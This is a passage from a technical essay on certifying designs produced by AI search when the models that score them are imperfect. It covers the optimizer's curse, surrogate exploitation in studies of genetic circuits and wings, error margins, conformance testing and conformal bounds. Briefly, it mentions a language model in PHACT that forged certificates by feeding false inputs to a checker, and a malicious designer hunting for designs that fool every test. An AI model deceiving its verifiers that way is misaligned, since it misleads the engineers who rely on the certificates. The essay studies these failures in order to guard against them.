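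Yet the same method can predict well inside the tested region. Tuo and Wu proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, the predictions in a region approach the truth as measurements fill it more densely, even if θ is wrong. The discrepancy curve compensates for the error in θ. Outside the region, no measurements constrain that curve, so a wrong θ can cause much larger prediction errors.

### A simple machine

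Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) illustrated the problem with a machine that turns effort, x, into useful work. With no losses, it would deliver 0.65 units of work for each unit of effort. Friction takes a growing share, and the true output is

y = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

The engineer's model, y = θx, leaves out friction. Suppose she measures the output at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and chooses the θ that minimizes the sum of squared errors. With exact measurements, she gets θ = 0.558. The table compares this value with the true efficiency, 0.65, and gives the discrepancy each would need.

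| Effort x | True output | Model with θ = 0.558 | δ needed | Model with θ = 0.65 | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.12 | +0.07 | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 | +0.02 | 1.95 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.23 | −0.06 | 2.60 | −0.43 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.16 | −4.66 | 13.00 | −6.50 |

In the range she tested, the fitted model is off by at most 0.07. At an effort of 20, which is outside that range, it predicts 11.16 units of work, which is 72% too high. A certificate that the machine delivers at least 10 units of work at that effort would hold in the model but be false for the real machine.

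The usual statistics wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about as large as the errors of the fit, so those errors are easy to overlook. If she assumes that the straight line is right, she will calculate a 95% interval for θ of about 0.54 to 0.58, which is far from the true value. Taking 100 times as many measurements would shrink the interval to a tenth of its width, but it would still be centred near 0.558. More data would eventually reveal that the points follow a curve, but only if she checked for one.

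Adding a discrepancy term corrects the predictions between 1 and 4. At 20, the standard Gaussian process widens the interval but barely changes her prediction, because its average curve returns to zero far from the measurements. Knowing the true efficiency would make the prediction there worse. With θ = 0.65 and no discrepancy term, the prediction is 13, twice the real output.

Knowing how the machine works can help her find θ. If she knows that the losses disappear as the effort approaches zero, then the output per unit of effort must approach θ. In exact measurements, this ratio is 0.54 at an effort of 4, then rises to 0.57, 0.59 and 0.62 as the effort falls to 1. Extending the trend to zero effort gives an estimate for θ of about 0.65.

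Even that doesn't determine how the losses grow. Consider a different law of friction, under which the output would be

y = 0.65x e^(−x/22)

At the four efforts she tested, this formula and the true one differ by at most 0.006, too little for her measurements to distinguish them. At an effort of 20 they give 5.2 and 6.5. At 60 they give 2.6 and 9.75, where one curve is falling and the other is still rising. Both have the correct θ. To choose between them, she would have to measure the machine at higher efforts or have independent reasons to trust one account of friction.

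### Recent attempts to predict beyond the data

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) reviews the methods for dealing with this problem. Total error consists of missing physics, wrong parameters and inexact numerical solutions, but Smyl notes that these parts can be partly mixed together and that data can identify only some combinations of them. For the simple machine, a low θ partly made up for the friction missing from the model.

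Smyl divides the remedies into explicit methods, which add a correction to the model, as Kennedy and O'Hagan did, and implicit methods, which leave the equations unchanged and widen the stated uncertainty. In one implicit method, engineers run a slow, accurate simulation and a fast, less accurate one on the same set of cases, and record the average difference and its spread. If the fast model is 2 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1, they subtract 2 from its later predictions and add the spread to their estimate of the noise. This is a sensible way to use a surrogate, but, like checking a force field against DFT, it only measures the difference between two models.

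The wider interval can also be misleading if it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Smyl shows that the errors of two simulations, one of a steel plate clamped at its edge and one of electrical voltages, depart markedly from a bell curve. A 95% interval could then miss the true value much more often than one time in twenty. Errors in a model also tend to have a pattern, so they may all be in the same direction in the cases where a design is most vulnerable.

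Li and Xiong developed a method specifically for predicting outside the tested range. They divide the discrepancy into three parts: one that is present even when θ has its true value, one proportional to the error in θ, and a remainder that grows with the square of that error. To make θ identifiable, they require the first part's average over a chosen region to equal a fixed number. If nobody has information about that number, they set it to zero.

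Li and Xiong tested the method on mirrors for the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. The mirrors consist of many thin layers, which mix when heated and then reflect less light. A Chinese company supplied 100 measurements at temperatures between 250 and 500 degrees. They fitted five methods to the measurements at 400 degrees or below and used them to predict the rest. Each method also gave intervals that should have contained 90% of the measurements.

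| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong, without the squared part | 0.028 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong, full method | 0.011 | 100% |

The full method had an error of 0.011, less than half that of any other method. This is small enough to be useful, since a perfect mirror has a reflectance of 1. Bayesian projected calibration gave fairly precise estimates of the mirrors' parameters, but every one of its high-temperature intervals missed the measured value.

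This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one material and one way of dividing the data, and Li and Xiong had to alter the data to meet the company's confidentiality rules. Most of their artificial tests favour the method because the simulator includes a term that grows with the square of the error in θ, exactly as the method assumes. The simple machine would be a harder test, because friction always lowers its output and so its discrepancy at the true θ can't average zero. Requiring a zero average over efforts from 0 to 4 would give θ ≈ 0.575 and a prediction of about 11.5 at an effort of 20.

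Recovering the true parameters isn't enough to predict outside the data, though Li and Xiong conclude that it is the key. In the simple machine, the correct θ fits at least two very different accounts of friction. Their experiment supports the more modest conclusion that well-chosen assumptions can let a model predict somewhat beyond its data. They could tell which of the five methods had well-chosen assumptions only because they already had the high-temperature measurements. Someone designing a mirror for untried temperatures would have had five sets of predictions and intervals, one of them entirely wrong, and no measurements to identify it.

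### A bounded error, for named quantities, in a named range

Experiments can't prove a model true, as Oreskes and colleagues argued, but they can support a limited statement that is very useful next to a certificate:

*For quantity q, under conditions in range R, the model's prediction is within b of the true value, with confidence c.*

Under the one set of conditions tested, we can be about 95% confident that the model underestimates the steel bar's sag by no more than 7.8 millimetres. If the specification allows a sag of 60 millimetres, the predicted 50 leaves a margin of 10, which is enough. If it allows only 55, the margin of 5 is too small, even though the proof is still valid. A proof can include a bound on the model's error from the start, so that the checker rejects designs whose margins are too small.

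The statement has to name its quantity because a model that is accurate on one quantity may not be accurate on another, as with the Orb force field. The sag measurements contain almost no information about the weight at which the bar will snap. At Sleipner, the designers needed both the force on the wall and the wall's strength, and an accurate figure for one wouldn't have made up for a bad figure for the other.

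A model that is accurate at two tested conditions can still be wrong between them. Suppose engineers test a footbridge with people walking at one step a second and at three steps a second, and their model predicts the sway correctly both times. At two steps a second, the walkers might match the bridge's natural frequency and make it sway violently. Extending the bound to the whole range requires closely spaced tests or a well-supported theory that rules out such sudden changes.

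Within those limits, validation supplies the evidence that a certificate lacks. The model can still make a prediction for a design outside the range, but no one has measured a limit on its error there.

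## Designs chosen because the model is wrong about them

A limit on a model's error usually comes from tests on designs that nobody chose for their predicted performance. Suppose a model of DNA melting has errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. It overestimates the melting temperature by more than 2.5 °C for only one strand in twenty. This rate holds for strands picked at random, but an AI system that searches for the best strand returns the one with the highest predicted melting temperature. That prediction can be high because the strand does melt at a high temperature or because the model overestimates it.

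Suppose also that 1,000 candidate strands all really melt at 44 °C, one degree too low for a job that requires 45 °C. The model will overestimate the melting temperature of about 50 of them by more than 2.5 degrees, and the search will return the strand with the largest overestimate. On average, that strand will have a predicted melting temperature of 48.9 °C. It will have a valid certificate and a margin of 3.9 degrees, more than the 2.5 degrees that the tests seemed to allow for, but it will still melt at 44 °C.

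### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates have no general tendency to be too high. They were writing about business decisions, but the reasoning applies to any list of candidates. Write each design's score as

score = truth + error

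and assume that the error averages zero for every design. Let b be the design that is really best and w the design with the highest score. Since w won, its score is at least as high as b's. The score of b is right on average, because nobody picked b for its score. And b is at least as good as w, because b is the best there is. Therefore

average score of w ≥ truth of b ≥ average truth of w

The winner's score is too high on average, unless the errors are too small ever to change which design wins.

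The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. The winner is then the design with the largest error. The last column applies this to strands that all really melt at 44 °C.

| Candidates | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Winner's predicted melting temperature |
|---|---|---|
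| 3 | 0.85 | 45.3 °C |
| 30 | 2.0 | 47.1 °C |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 48.9 °C |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 51.3 °C |

The error grows slowly, and the apparent margin grows with it. Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations to the error. The best of a million strands seems to have 6.3 degrees to spare but is exactly as bad as the others, so a wider margin after a longer search may be no evidence of a better design. Similar designs tend to share their errors, so a million small variations on one strand would behave like a much shorter list of independent designs.

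Real candidates also differ in quality, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values lay one standard deviation of error apart. The winner was overrated by 0.54 standard deviations, and it was the best option 73% of the time. With the options three standard deviations apart, the figures were 0.07 and 98%. (These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. The original simulation had greatly understated the disappointment, for example giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.) The curse therefore becomes more severe as the differences between designs shrink relative to the model's error. This is likely to happen near the end of a long search, when every remaining candidate looks excellent.

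### Rare, large errors

Assuming that a model's errors follow a single bell curve is optimistic, because many models are accurate for familiar designs and badly wrong about a few strange ones. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 999 designs in every thousand, and of 10 for the remaining one. The standard deviation over all designs is still only about 1.05. If engineers test 100 designs at random, there is about a 90% chance that the test will include none of the strange ones and the model will look excellent.

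If a search scores a million equally good candidates, about a thousand of them will be strange, and the most overrated of these will have an error of about 32. No ordinary design will have an error much above 5, so the search will nearly always return a strange one. A model that is accurate on average can therefore have an error thirty times the typical size for the design that people are about to build.

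Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call a similar problem the "optimization illusion". They design tiny coils for high-frequency chips, using a surrogate in place of a slow electromagnetic simulation. Even when the surrogate does well on test designs held back from its training, the search may find a coil that seems to meet the target but misses it in the full simulation. They say this happens when the search leaves the region covered by the training data, especially near the limits of performance.

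### Genetic circuits ranked by a cheap simulator

A genetic circuit is a set of genes that switch one another on and off so that a cell follows a simple logical rule, such as making a protein only when two chemicals are both present. Biologists build these circuits from gates, which are genes whose responses they have measured individually. A program can prove that a circuit's wiring gives the right output for every combination of inputs. But the proof doesn't depend on which gate is used in each position, and some choices work much better than others in a cell, so biologists need a simulator to rank them.

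Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, scored 21,362 circuit designs with a simulator that takes little compute and with several more detailed models. Each design combines three or four gates from one of five published libraries, which were made for *E. coli*, yeast and a gut bacterium. The simulator calculates what an average cell would do and gives higher scores to circuits with a wide gap between their "on" and "off" outputs. Some of the detailed models allow for differences between individual cells. Others calculate how much the circuit slows the cell's growth or how quickly the circuit responds.

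Treating each detailed model in turn as the reference, Flynn measured what people would lose by building the cheap simulator's favourite:

regret = (best reference score − reference score of the favourite) / (best reference score − worst reference score)

A regret of 0 means the design the fast simulator ranked first is also the best according to the reference, and 1 means it is the worst. The average regret over 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference was 0.369. It was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only six. Picking at random among designs with correct wiring would give about 0.54, so the fast simulator was useful, though far from reliable.

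The low-compute simulator's usefulness depended heavily on the reference. For the yeast library, average regret was 0.113 when the reference was signal quality across individual cells and 0.801 when it was growth. The simulator does not model the load that a circuit puts on a cell, and it tended to select gates that slow growth. This is partly a specification gap, because predicting growth was not part of the simulator's task. Flynn acknowledges that regret combines the effects of a different goal and a cruder model.

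High regret shows only that a search guided by the fast simulator will end up in the wrong part of the design space. It does not show that the simulator overrated the resulting design. A design can be far from the best and still meet its specification, in which case its certificate is true.

To test whether real searches find such designs, Flynn had language models from Anthropic propose circuits. When the models received the fast simulator's score for each proposal and revised it, average regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. Regret did not rise when a program instead kept the best of several independent proposals. At the heaviest setting, the more capable Opus 4.5 found the design that the fast simulator scored highest in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for Haiku 4.5. Opus was better at the assigned task, but its results were slightly worse, if anything, with regret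 0.053 higher and an uncertainty interval that nearly included zero.

To help identify the cause, Flynn ran a control experiment on one yeast circuit, judging the same proposals, selected by the same fast simulator's score, against two references. The design that the fast simulator scored highest was a poor choice for growth, and regret on growth rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search went on. The same design was the best possible choice for separating "on" from "off" signals, and regret on that measure fell from 0.313 to 0.199. More searching brought the proposals closer to this design in both cases, which helped only where the fast simulator was right about it.

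The reference scores combine laboratory measurements of single gates, not tests of whole circuits, so this study doesn't show how well even the detailed models would predict a complete circuit in a living cell. The exact size of the regret is also uncertain because the main calculation places each set of gates in only one order. When Flynn tried every order for eight of the combinations, regret stayed above zero in all of them but changed by 0.273 on average, and the worst case in the whole study fell from 0.999 to 0.123.

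### Wings that the better model could not score

A search can also lead to designs for which the more accurate model gives no answer. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), search programs and AI agents designed wings for aircraft flying slightly below the speed of sound. Each wing is a list of 38 numbers, and its score is the ratio of lift to drag. A surrogate estimates that ratio in about a second. A flow simulation, which solves equations for the air around the wing, takes about 30 hours of processor time. Each search could use at most 32 flow simulations, and up to 4,096 surrogate predictions to choose which wings to simulate.

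Of the 6,629 flow simulations requested in the study, 4,009 returned no score. In 2,730 of these, the software could not build an acceptable mesh for the air around the wing. Most of the other failures were simulations that ran out of time or crashed. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that finished, and Yang and colleagues found that it often predicted strong performance in regions where the flow simulation was unreliable.

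They also tried to predict the failures. Given one wing that fails and one that succeeds, a predictor that guesses will rate the failing wing as riskier half the time. Three predictors trained on existing wings rated the failing wing as riskier 65 to 71% of the time on other wings from the same collection, and 41 to 75% of the time on wings proposed by the search programs. The predictors did worst on wings designed for low lift, where none did noticeably better than guessing. A checker that used such a predictor to decide when to return *unknown* would be least dependable on some of the designs that a search is likely to submit.

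A missing score does not show that a wing is bad. When Yang and colleagues ran the same meshing software with a different setting on 1,913 failed shapes, it produced acceptable meshes for 604 that had failed under the standard setting. Their reference is also a simulation, and they did not test any wing in a wind tunnel. The study therefore gives good evidence that searches move toward designs for which the surrogate's predictions can't be confirmed, but it gives no evidence about how the unscored wings would fly.

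### Checking the favourites with a better model

The most obvious remedy is to make a shortlist with the fast model and choose from it with a better one. Flynn tested a rule that uses 34% of the available compute to re-score the fast simulator's top designs with the reference. On average, the rule's regret was 0.016 above the best achievable, compared with 0.305 for the fast simulator alone and 0.034 for the reference alone, which used up the compute after fewer designs. Re-scoring beat the fast simulator in 330 of 360 tests. Flynn chose 34% using the same data, so the gain on a new library will probably be somewhat smaller.

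Re-scoring can't help if every design on the shortlist has the same fault. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of one search program that differed in how they used the 32 flow simulations. The table shows how many searches out of ten ended by recommending a wing with a valid score.

| Use of the flow simulations | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the surrogate's favourites in order | 0 | 4 | 5 |
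| Use each result to choose the next wing from a fixed list | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Use each result to change what the search proposes | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Choosing more cleverly from a fixed list did not change these counts; the program had to propose different wings. When the fixed-list versions succeeded, their wings were slightly better, with an average ratio of 33.2 instead of 33.0 at medium lift, but most of their searches produced nothing usable.

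However, feeding the better model's results back into the search weakens certification, because the search can then exploit that model's errors too. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of bad designs, and a designer that has only bad designs keeps submitting new ones until one passes. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance of a false certificate is 63% within 100 attempts and over 99% within 500. WingBench guards against this by grading each search's recommended wing separately and never returning the grade to the search. A certification scheme could likewise reserve one model or experiment for the final design, and count how many designs had already failed that test.

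### Discounting high scores and staying close to known designs

Another approach is to distrust high scores from the start. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what people expected before they saw it. If true quality and error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations τ and σ, the best estimate is

expected truth = average + (score − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

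When quality and error vary equally, half of the winner's lead over the average is error, and the correction removes that half. For the strands that all melt at 44 °C, τ is zero and the correction removes the whole lead. But σ has to describe the designs the search returns. If engineers estimate σ from ordinary designs, as in the example with rare, large errors, the correction will be far too small.

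Programs can also try to identify unreliable scores. Flynn ran many copies of the fast simulator with slightly different parameters and penalized designs whose results were poor in the worst cases or varied a lot. Of 608 selections made in ways like this, 61 had lower regret than the ordinary choice, 137 had higher regret and 410 were no different. The variation among the copies was almost unrelated to the simulator's real shortcomings. Changing the parameters does not add effects that the simulator leaves out, so all the copies could give similar but wrong results for a design.

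A search can instead penalize designs that are far from those already tested. One AI agent in WingBench did this without being told to. The surrogate had predicted a ratio of 35.7 for a wing that reached only 33.15 in the flow simulation, so the agent began subtracting a penalty proportional to the distance from the nearest known wing. Its next wing scored 33.40, and the one after that was no better. This is a single case, and the agent had set the size of the penalty from two results.

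The penalty also favors wings much like the existing ones, when the purpose of searching with an AI system is to find different ones. And distance measures only the features that somebody thought to include, so it would not have revealed the effect of PEG on GATCCGGATC.

### Adding data where the search goes

Engineers can also simulate or build the designs a search returns, add the results to the model's data and search again. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) applied this method to power modules, the packages of chips that switch large currents in electric vehicles. Yeh built a database of 60 simulated designs with different layers of copper and ceramic, trained surrogates on it, and then simulated the designs the searches selected.

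Predictions of the modules' warping were off by 0.5% on average, but predictions of stress in the brittle ceramic were up to 26% too low at the edges of the permitted range, where the searches had gone. After two rounds of added data, the stress error fell to between 1 and 10%. None of the designs that Yeh confirmed by simulation had lower ceramic stress than the best one already in the database.

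It matters that the new data come from designs the search has chosen. Flynn trained a program to predict how far the low-compute simulator's signal scores would be from the reference. On randomly chosen test designs, its predictions accounted for 52 to 97% of the variation in the error, depending on the library. On designs returned by the searches, they accounted for a median of only 21%. For growth, the median was 74%, so some errors follow a pattern simple enough to learn from ordinary designs.

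Adding data can't make a surrogate more accurate than the source of that data. Yeh's simulation differed from the measured warping of a real module by 15 to 34%, depending on the stage of manufacture, and its ceramic stress values changed with mesh size. Running more simulations would not correct those errors, and measuring real modules in each round would take longer and cost more.

### An honest search and a dishonest one

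The optimizer's curse does not require a designer with bad aims. Its derivation does not depend on who or what produces the candidates, and a program that generates strands at random and keeps the best would be affected just as much. In PHACT, by contrast, the language model forged certificates by giving the checker false inputs. The optimizer's curse can occur even when every input is true, every calculation is correct and every step of the search is open to inspection.

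Trusting the designer therefore does not solve the problem, but an honest designer can make it easier to correct by reporting how many candidates it scored, so that people can discount the winner's margin accordingly. The certificate does not contain that number. A strand that a chemist wrote down for some other reason could have the same predicted temperature as the best of a million candidates, and an equally valid proof, but the chemist's strand deserves more confidence.

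A fresh test also works better when the search is honest than when the designer intends harm. If the new test's errors are unrelated to the original model's, they did not affect which design was selected, so they are as likely to make the design look worse as better. Two computer models often share assumptions and may err in the same direction, so a laboratory experiment is the safer choice of test. A designer that intends harm could look for a design that both models are wrong about, or one that passes the experiment and fails later.

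## Certificates that allow for model error

A certificate can remain valid despite errors in its model, even when the search seeks out those errors, if somebody can put a limit on how large they get. Suppose chemists knew that the nearest-neighbour model never overestimates a melting temperature by more than 3 °C, whichever strand a search returns. Strands that actually melt at 44 °C would then have predictions of 47 °C at most. A checker that accepted only predictions above 48 °C for the 45 °C job would reject them all, however many candidates the search tried.

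### A margin larger than the error

Write model(c) for the predicted quantity under conditions c, real(c) for the value the real object would have, and L for the upper limit in the specification. Suppose that for all conditions of use

|real(c) − model(c)| ≤ ε

and that the certificate proves, with some margin m larger than ε,

model(c) ≤ L − m

Then

real(c) ≤ model(c) + ε ≤ L − m + ε < L

and the real object meets its specification. The same argument works upside down for a lower limit. (Here ε is a distance, such as a number of degrees. In the earlier formula for plans with many steps, it was a probability.)

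Suppose a battery pack must stay below 60 °C while it charges, at any outdoor temperature between 0 and 35 °C. A checker proves that the pack in the model never gets hotter than 52 °C, which leaves a margin of 8 degrees. If the model is never more than 5 degrees wrong, the real pack stays at or below 57 °C. If the model can be 9 degrees wrong, the proof is still valid, but the real pack could reach 61 °C.

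The proof supplies m, but the value of ε is an empirical claim. This claim is demanding because it must hold for the hottest cell in the hottest minute of the hottest permitted day.

Engineers may know only how wrong the model is over one short step. Suppose each step adds an error of at most e, and the system multiplies whatever error is already there by a. After n steps the total error is at most

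e (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

With e = 0.1 degrees and 50 steps, this comes to about 1 degree if a is 0.9, and about 116 degrees if a is 1.1, although the model is equally accurate at each step in both cases. A designer may therefore gain more by choosing a system that damps disturbances than by improving the model.

### Proving the property for a whole set of models

In robust control, engineers prove that a property holds for every model in a set. If the real system behaves like one of those models, it has the property too, even if nobody knows which one.

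Consider a controller that keeps a tank of water at a target temperature. Once a minute it measures how far the water is from the target and adds a burst of heating or cooling in proportion. If k is the strength of its response and b is how strongly the water reacts to each burst, then

next error = (1 − kb) × present error

The error shrinks toward zero as long as the multiplier is between −1 and 1. Suppose the engineers' best estimate of b is 0.5, but they are sure only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

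| Reaction of the water, b | Multiplier with k = 2 | Multiplier with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (best estimate) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Both controllers would pass a certificate for the best estimate alone, but only the first passes one for the whole set. If b = 0.8, the second controller (k = 3) makes the water swing between too hot and too cold, and the swings grow by 40% each minute. The multiplier changes linearly with b, so checking the two ends of the range covers every value between them.

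Every model in this set assumes that the heat arrives before the next measurement. If it arrives a minute late and b is 0.8, a value the set includes, the controller with k = 2 produces swings that grow by about 26% a minute. Widening the set to include delays would fix this particular omission, but it would also mean rejecting some controllers that would have worked.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), researchers used the gap between a simulator and real robots to build an uncertain model, then designed and verified controllers entirely in simulation. They tested the controllers on a physical four-legged robot and on the small robots of the Robotarium, a shared laboratory, and report that all the demonstrations succeeded.

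They checked the uncertain model by random sampling, which is weaker than a proof for every member. After N random runs, the confidence that at most a fraction p of possible runs would be less safe than the worst one seen is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 300 runs, there is about 95% confidence that no more than 1% of runs of the uncertain model would be worse than the worst of the 300. The successes on hardware are evidence that the set was wide enough for those robots on those tasks, but they can't establish that it will be wide enough for the next task.

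### Models that enclose the measurements

Conformance testing uses recordings of the real system to look for a bound on how far the system differs from the model. In one version, the model predicts a range of possible outputs at each moment, called its reachable set, instead of a single output. The model is *reachset-conformant* if these ranges contain every output the real system can produce. A proof that the ranges never touch a forbidden region then also applies to the real system.

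*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls this relation necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the real system. But nobody can record everything the system might do, so engineers look for the narrowest ranges that contain all their measurements.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this for a car brake on a test bench. They recorded pressure and braking torque during eight hard stops from 100 km/h, with the brake hot or cold, wet or dry, and in one case corroded. They fitted the ranges to six of the stops, and the resulting model also enclosed every measurement from the other two.

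Their guarantee concerns the chance that a new test will stay within the ranges. On average over possible sets of test data, that chance is at least

1 − p / (n + 1)

where p is the number of widths fitted to the data and n the number of tests. It assumes that the tests are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new test comes from the same mixture of conditions as the old ones and nothing but chance decided which came last. With six widths and six tests, the formula guarantees only 1/7, or about 14%. A guarantee of 95% would take 119 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few to be useful in practice, and that the tests would also need different braking commands, since all eight used the same one.

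They then doubled the strength of the pressure controller's response and ran another stop. For part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the brake's behaviour fell outside the old model's ranges. After they refitted the model with the new recording, its ranges contained the brake's behaviour again. When engineers have changed a system and have no recordings of the new version, the researchers recommend using engineering judgement to widen the ranges, but say that this carries no statistical guarantee. The same applies to a new design from an AI system until somebody builds and measures it.

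Enclosing each moment separately is also too weak for some specifications. A rule about the order of events, such as "the valve opens only after the pressure has fallen", requires the model to reproduce a whole recording in a single run, which is *trace conformance*. If the rule also concerns internal states, such as the speed of a joint, the model has to reproduce those too, which is *simulation conformance*. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, fitted models for reachset, trace and simulation conformance. For a simulated pendulum, the models fitted for reachset conformance enclosed about 99% of new recordings moment by moment but reproduced none of them as whole sequences.

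Another test used measurements from a KUKA industrial robot arm. Models fitted to 200 recordings, each half a second long, reproduced about 98% of new ones, slightly more than the guaranteed average of 97%. This is good evidence that the method works when the new recordings resemble the old. The guarantee no longer holds if the arm works under different conditions.

### What a failed fit can show

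Sometimes no version of a model fits the data, and then the data have refuted it. Control engineers call this model invalidation.

Suppose the engineer of the simple machine claims that her frictionless model, y = θx, is never wrong by more than 0.05. At an effort of 1 the machine delivers 0.62, so θ must be between 0.57 and 0.67. At an effort of 4 it delivers 2.17, so θ must be between 0.53 and 0.555. No value of θ satisfies both conditions, so the two measurements disprove her claim.

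Suppose she claims only that the error is at most 0.1. Values of θ between about 0.54 and 0.57 agree with all four of her measurements, so the measurements don't rule out her claim. But at an effort of 20, the model is still wrong by more than 4 units.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that the error stays within ε in every condition of use. Oreskes and colleagues argued that agreement with data never proves such a claim. Because the counterexample tests the model and the stated error limit together, an engineer can keep the straight-line model by raising the limit, but the certificate then needs a larger margin. She can also wrongly reject a good model if she misreads her instruments.

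Invalidation is still worth attempting before anyone relies on a certificate, because it takes little effort when it succeeds. It is most informative when someone other than the designer chooses the tests and looks for conditions where ε is most likely to fail.

### Bounds from a sample of trials

Sampling methods allow the error to exceed a limit sometimes, and estimate how often it will. In *conformal prediction*, engineers run the real system many times, record the largest gap between prediction and reality in each run, and rank these gaps by size. If the next run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. After 99 runs there are 100 possible places, so there is at least a 95% chance that the new gap will be no larger than the 95th smallest of the old ones. Engineers don't need to assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution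 or know why the model errs.

Researchers choose the level, and it can be low. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which uses such bounds to control robots, sets the error rate at 10% for two tasks and 40% for a third that involved a rope.

Selection is a bigger problem for designs found by search. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) surrounds a robot's predicted path with a tube that should contain the real path. According to the paper, the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all the plans that the robot's planner examines, so applying it to the chosen plan requires a further assumption, which the optimizer's curse can make false.

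*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) remedies this by scoring each practice problem on the largest error among all the plans that the model would accept, so the bound doesn't depend on which plan the planner picks. This method requires more real trials, because each problem's score needs recordings of several plans instead of one.

Another way to cover untested cases is to use a limit on how quickly the gap can change between them. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a bound that applies to every state of a system and depends on such a limit. If engineers sample at points 0.2 units apart, and the gap changes by at most 5 per unit, then the gap anywhere between two points can exceed the measurement at the nearer point by at most 0.5. The bound then depends on an empirical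 claim about how quickly the gap can change. If a footbridge has a natural frequency that nobody suspected, a reasonable-looking guess at the limit could be far too small.

The recordings also have to come from the real system. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a detailed simulator such as Gazebo in place of the real system, so it measures only the gap between two models.

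*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method for finding a range for a robot's average performance, such as its success rate, from a small number of real trials, without bounding the gap between simulator and reality. Earlier methods either assume a limit on that gap or need matched pairs of trials, with the same box in the same place in the simulator and in reality. The new method uses simulators only to suggest how to bet on the next real trial.

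Suppose someone claims that a robot succeeds half the time. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit of money and bets on success. After each trial, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − 0.5)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore rejects the claim with 95% confidence. With λ = 1, every success multiplies the money by 1.5, and eight successes in a row are enough. If accurate simulators suggest that the robot nearly always succeeds, the gambler can bet more. With λ = 1.8, five successes in a row are enough, though a single failure would cost 90% of the money.

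Repeating this for every possible success rate leaves a range of rates that the trials have not rejected. A bad simulator makes the gambler lose money, which keeps the range wide but cannot make the certificate invalid. In tests on artificial data and real robots, Chen and Weng obtained ranges about 52% narrower than those from other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

This is an attractive way to use an untrusted model, because the model's errors reduce efficiency rather than safety. But it requires repeated trials of the actual robot under the conditions of use, and the result concerns only an average, so a robot that succeeds 95% of the time may still do something disastrous in the other 5%.

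### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its weapons laboratories assess the stockpile with simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and records of earlier tests. Their framework, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), uses the ratio

M / U

Here M is the margin between the estimated value of a performance measure and the lowest acceptable value, and U is the uncertainty. A ratio M/U above 1 is the condition m > ε from the transfer result, with U in place of ε.

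Suppose a component needs a score of at least 100 and the models predict 130, with an uncertainty of 20. The ratio is 1.5, but its meaning depends on how the analysts define U. If 20 is the largest possible error, the component is certain to pass. If errors follow a bell curve and 20 is two standard deviations, the chance of failure is about 0.1%. If 20 is one standard deviation, the chance is about 7%. In each case U includes only the errors that somebody has thought of, so an unsuspected effect that lowers the score by 35 would still make the component fail.

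The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the framework in 2008. *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (2013) quotes its finding that QMU is "a sound and valuable framework" for assessing confidence in the stockpile. In the same finding, the council listed serious problems in estimating U. The models treated some physical phenomena crudely or left them out, and there might be "unknown unknowns". The laboratories lacked the computing power to guarantee that their programs had converged on the right solutions, and they had given too little attention to experiments that would validate the models.

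Computers have become much faster since 2008, which helps with convergence but doesn't correct for a phenomenon missing from the equations. The laboratories could at least compare their models with more than a thousand American nuclear tests from before 1992, many of closely related designs. QMU is therefore a precedent for certifying small departures from what has been extensively tested at full scale, but a much weaker one for certifying something new.

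### Watching the design while it runs

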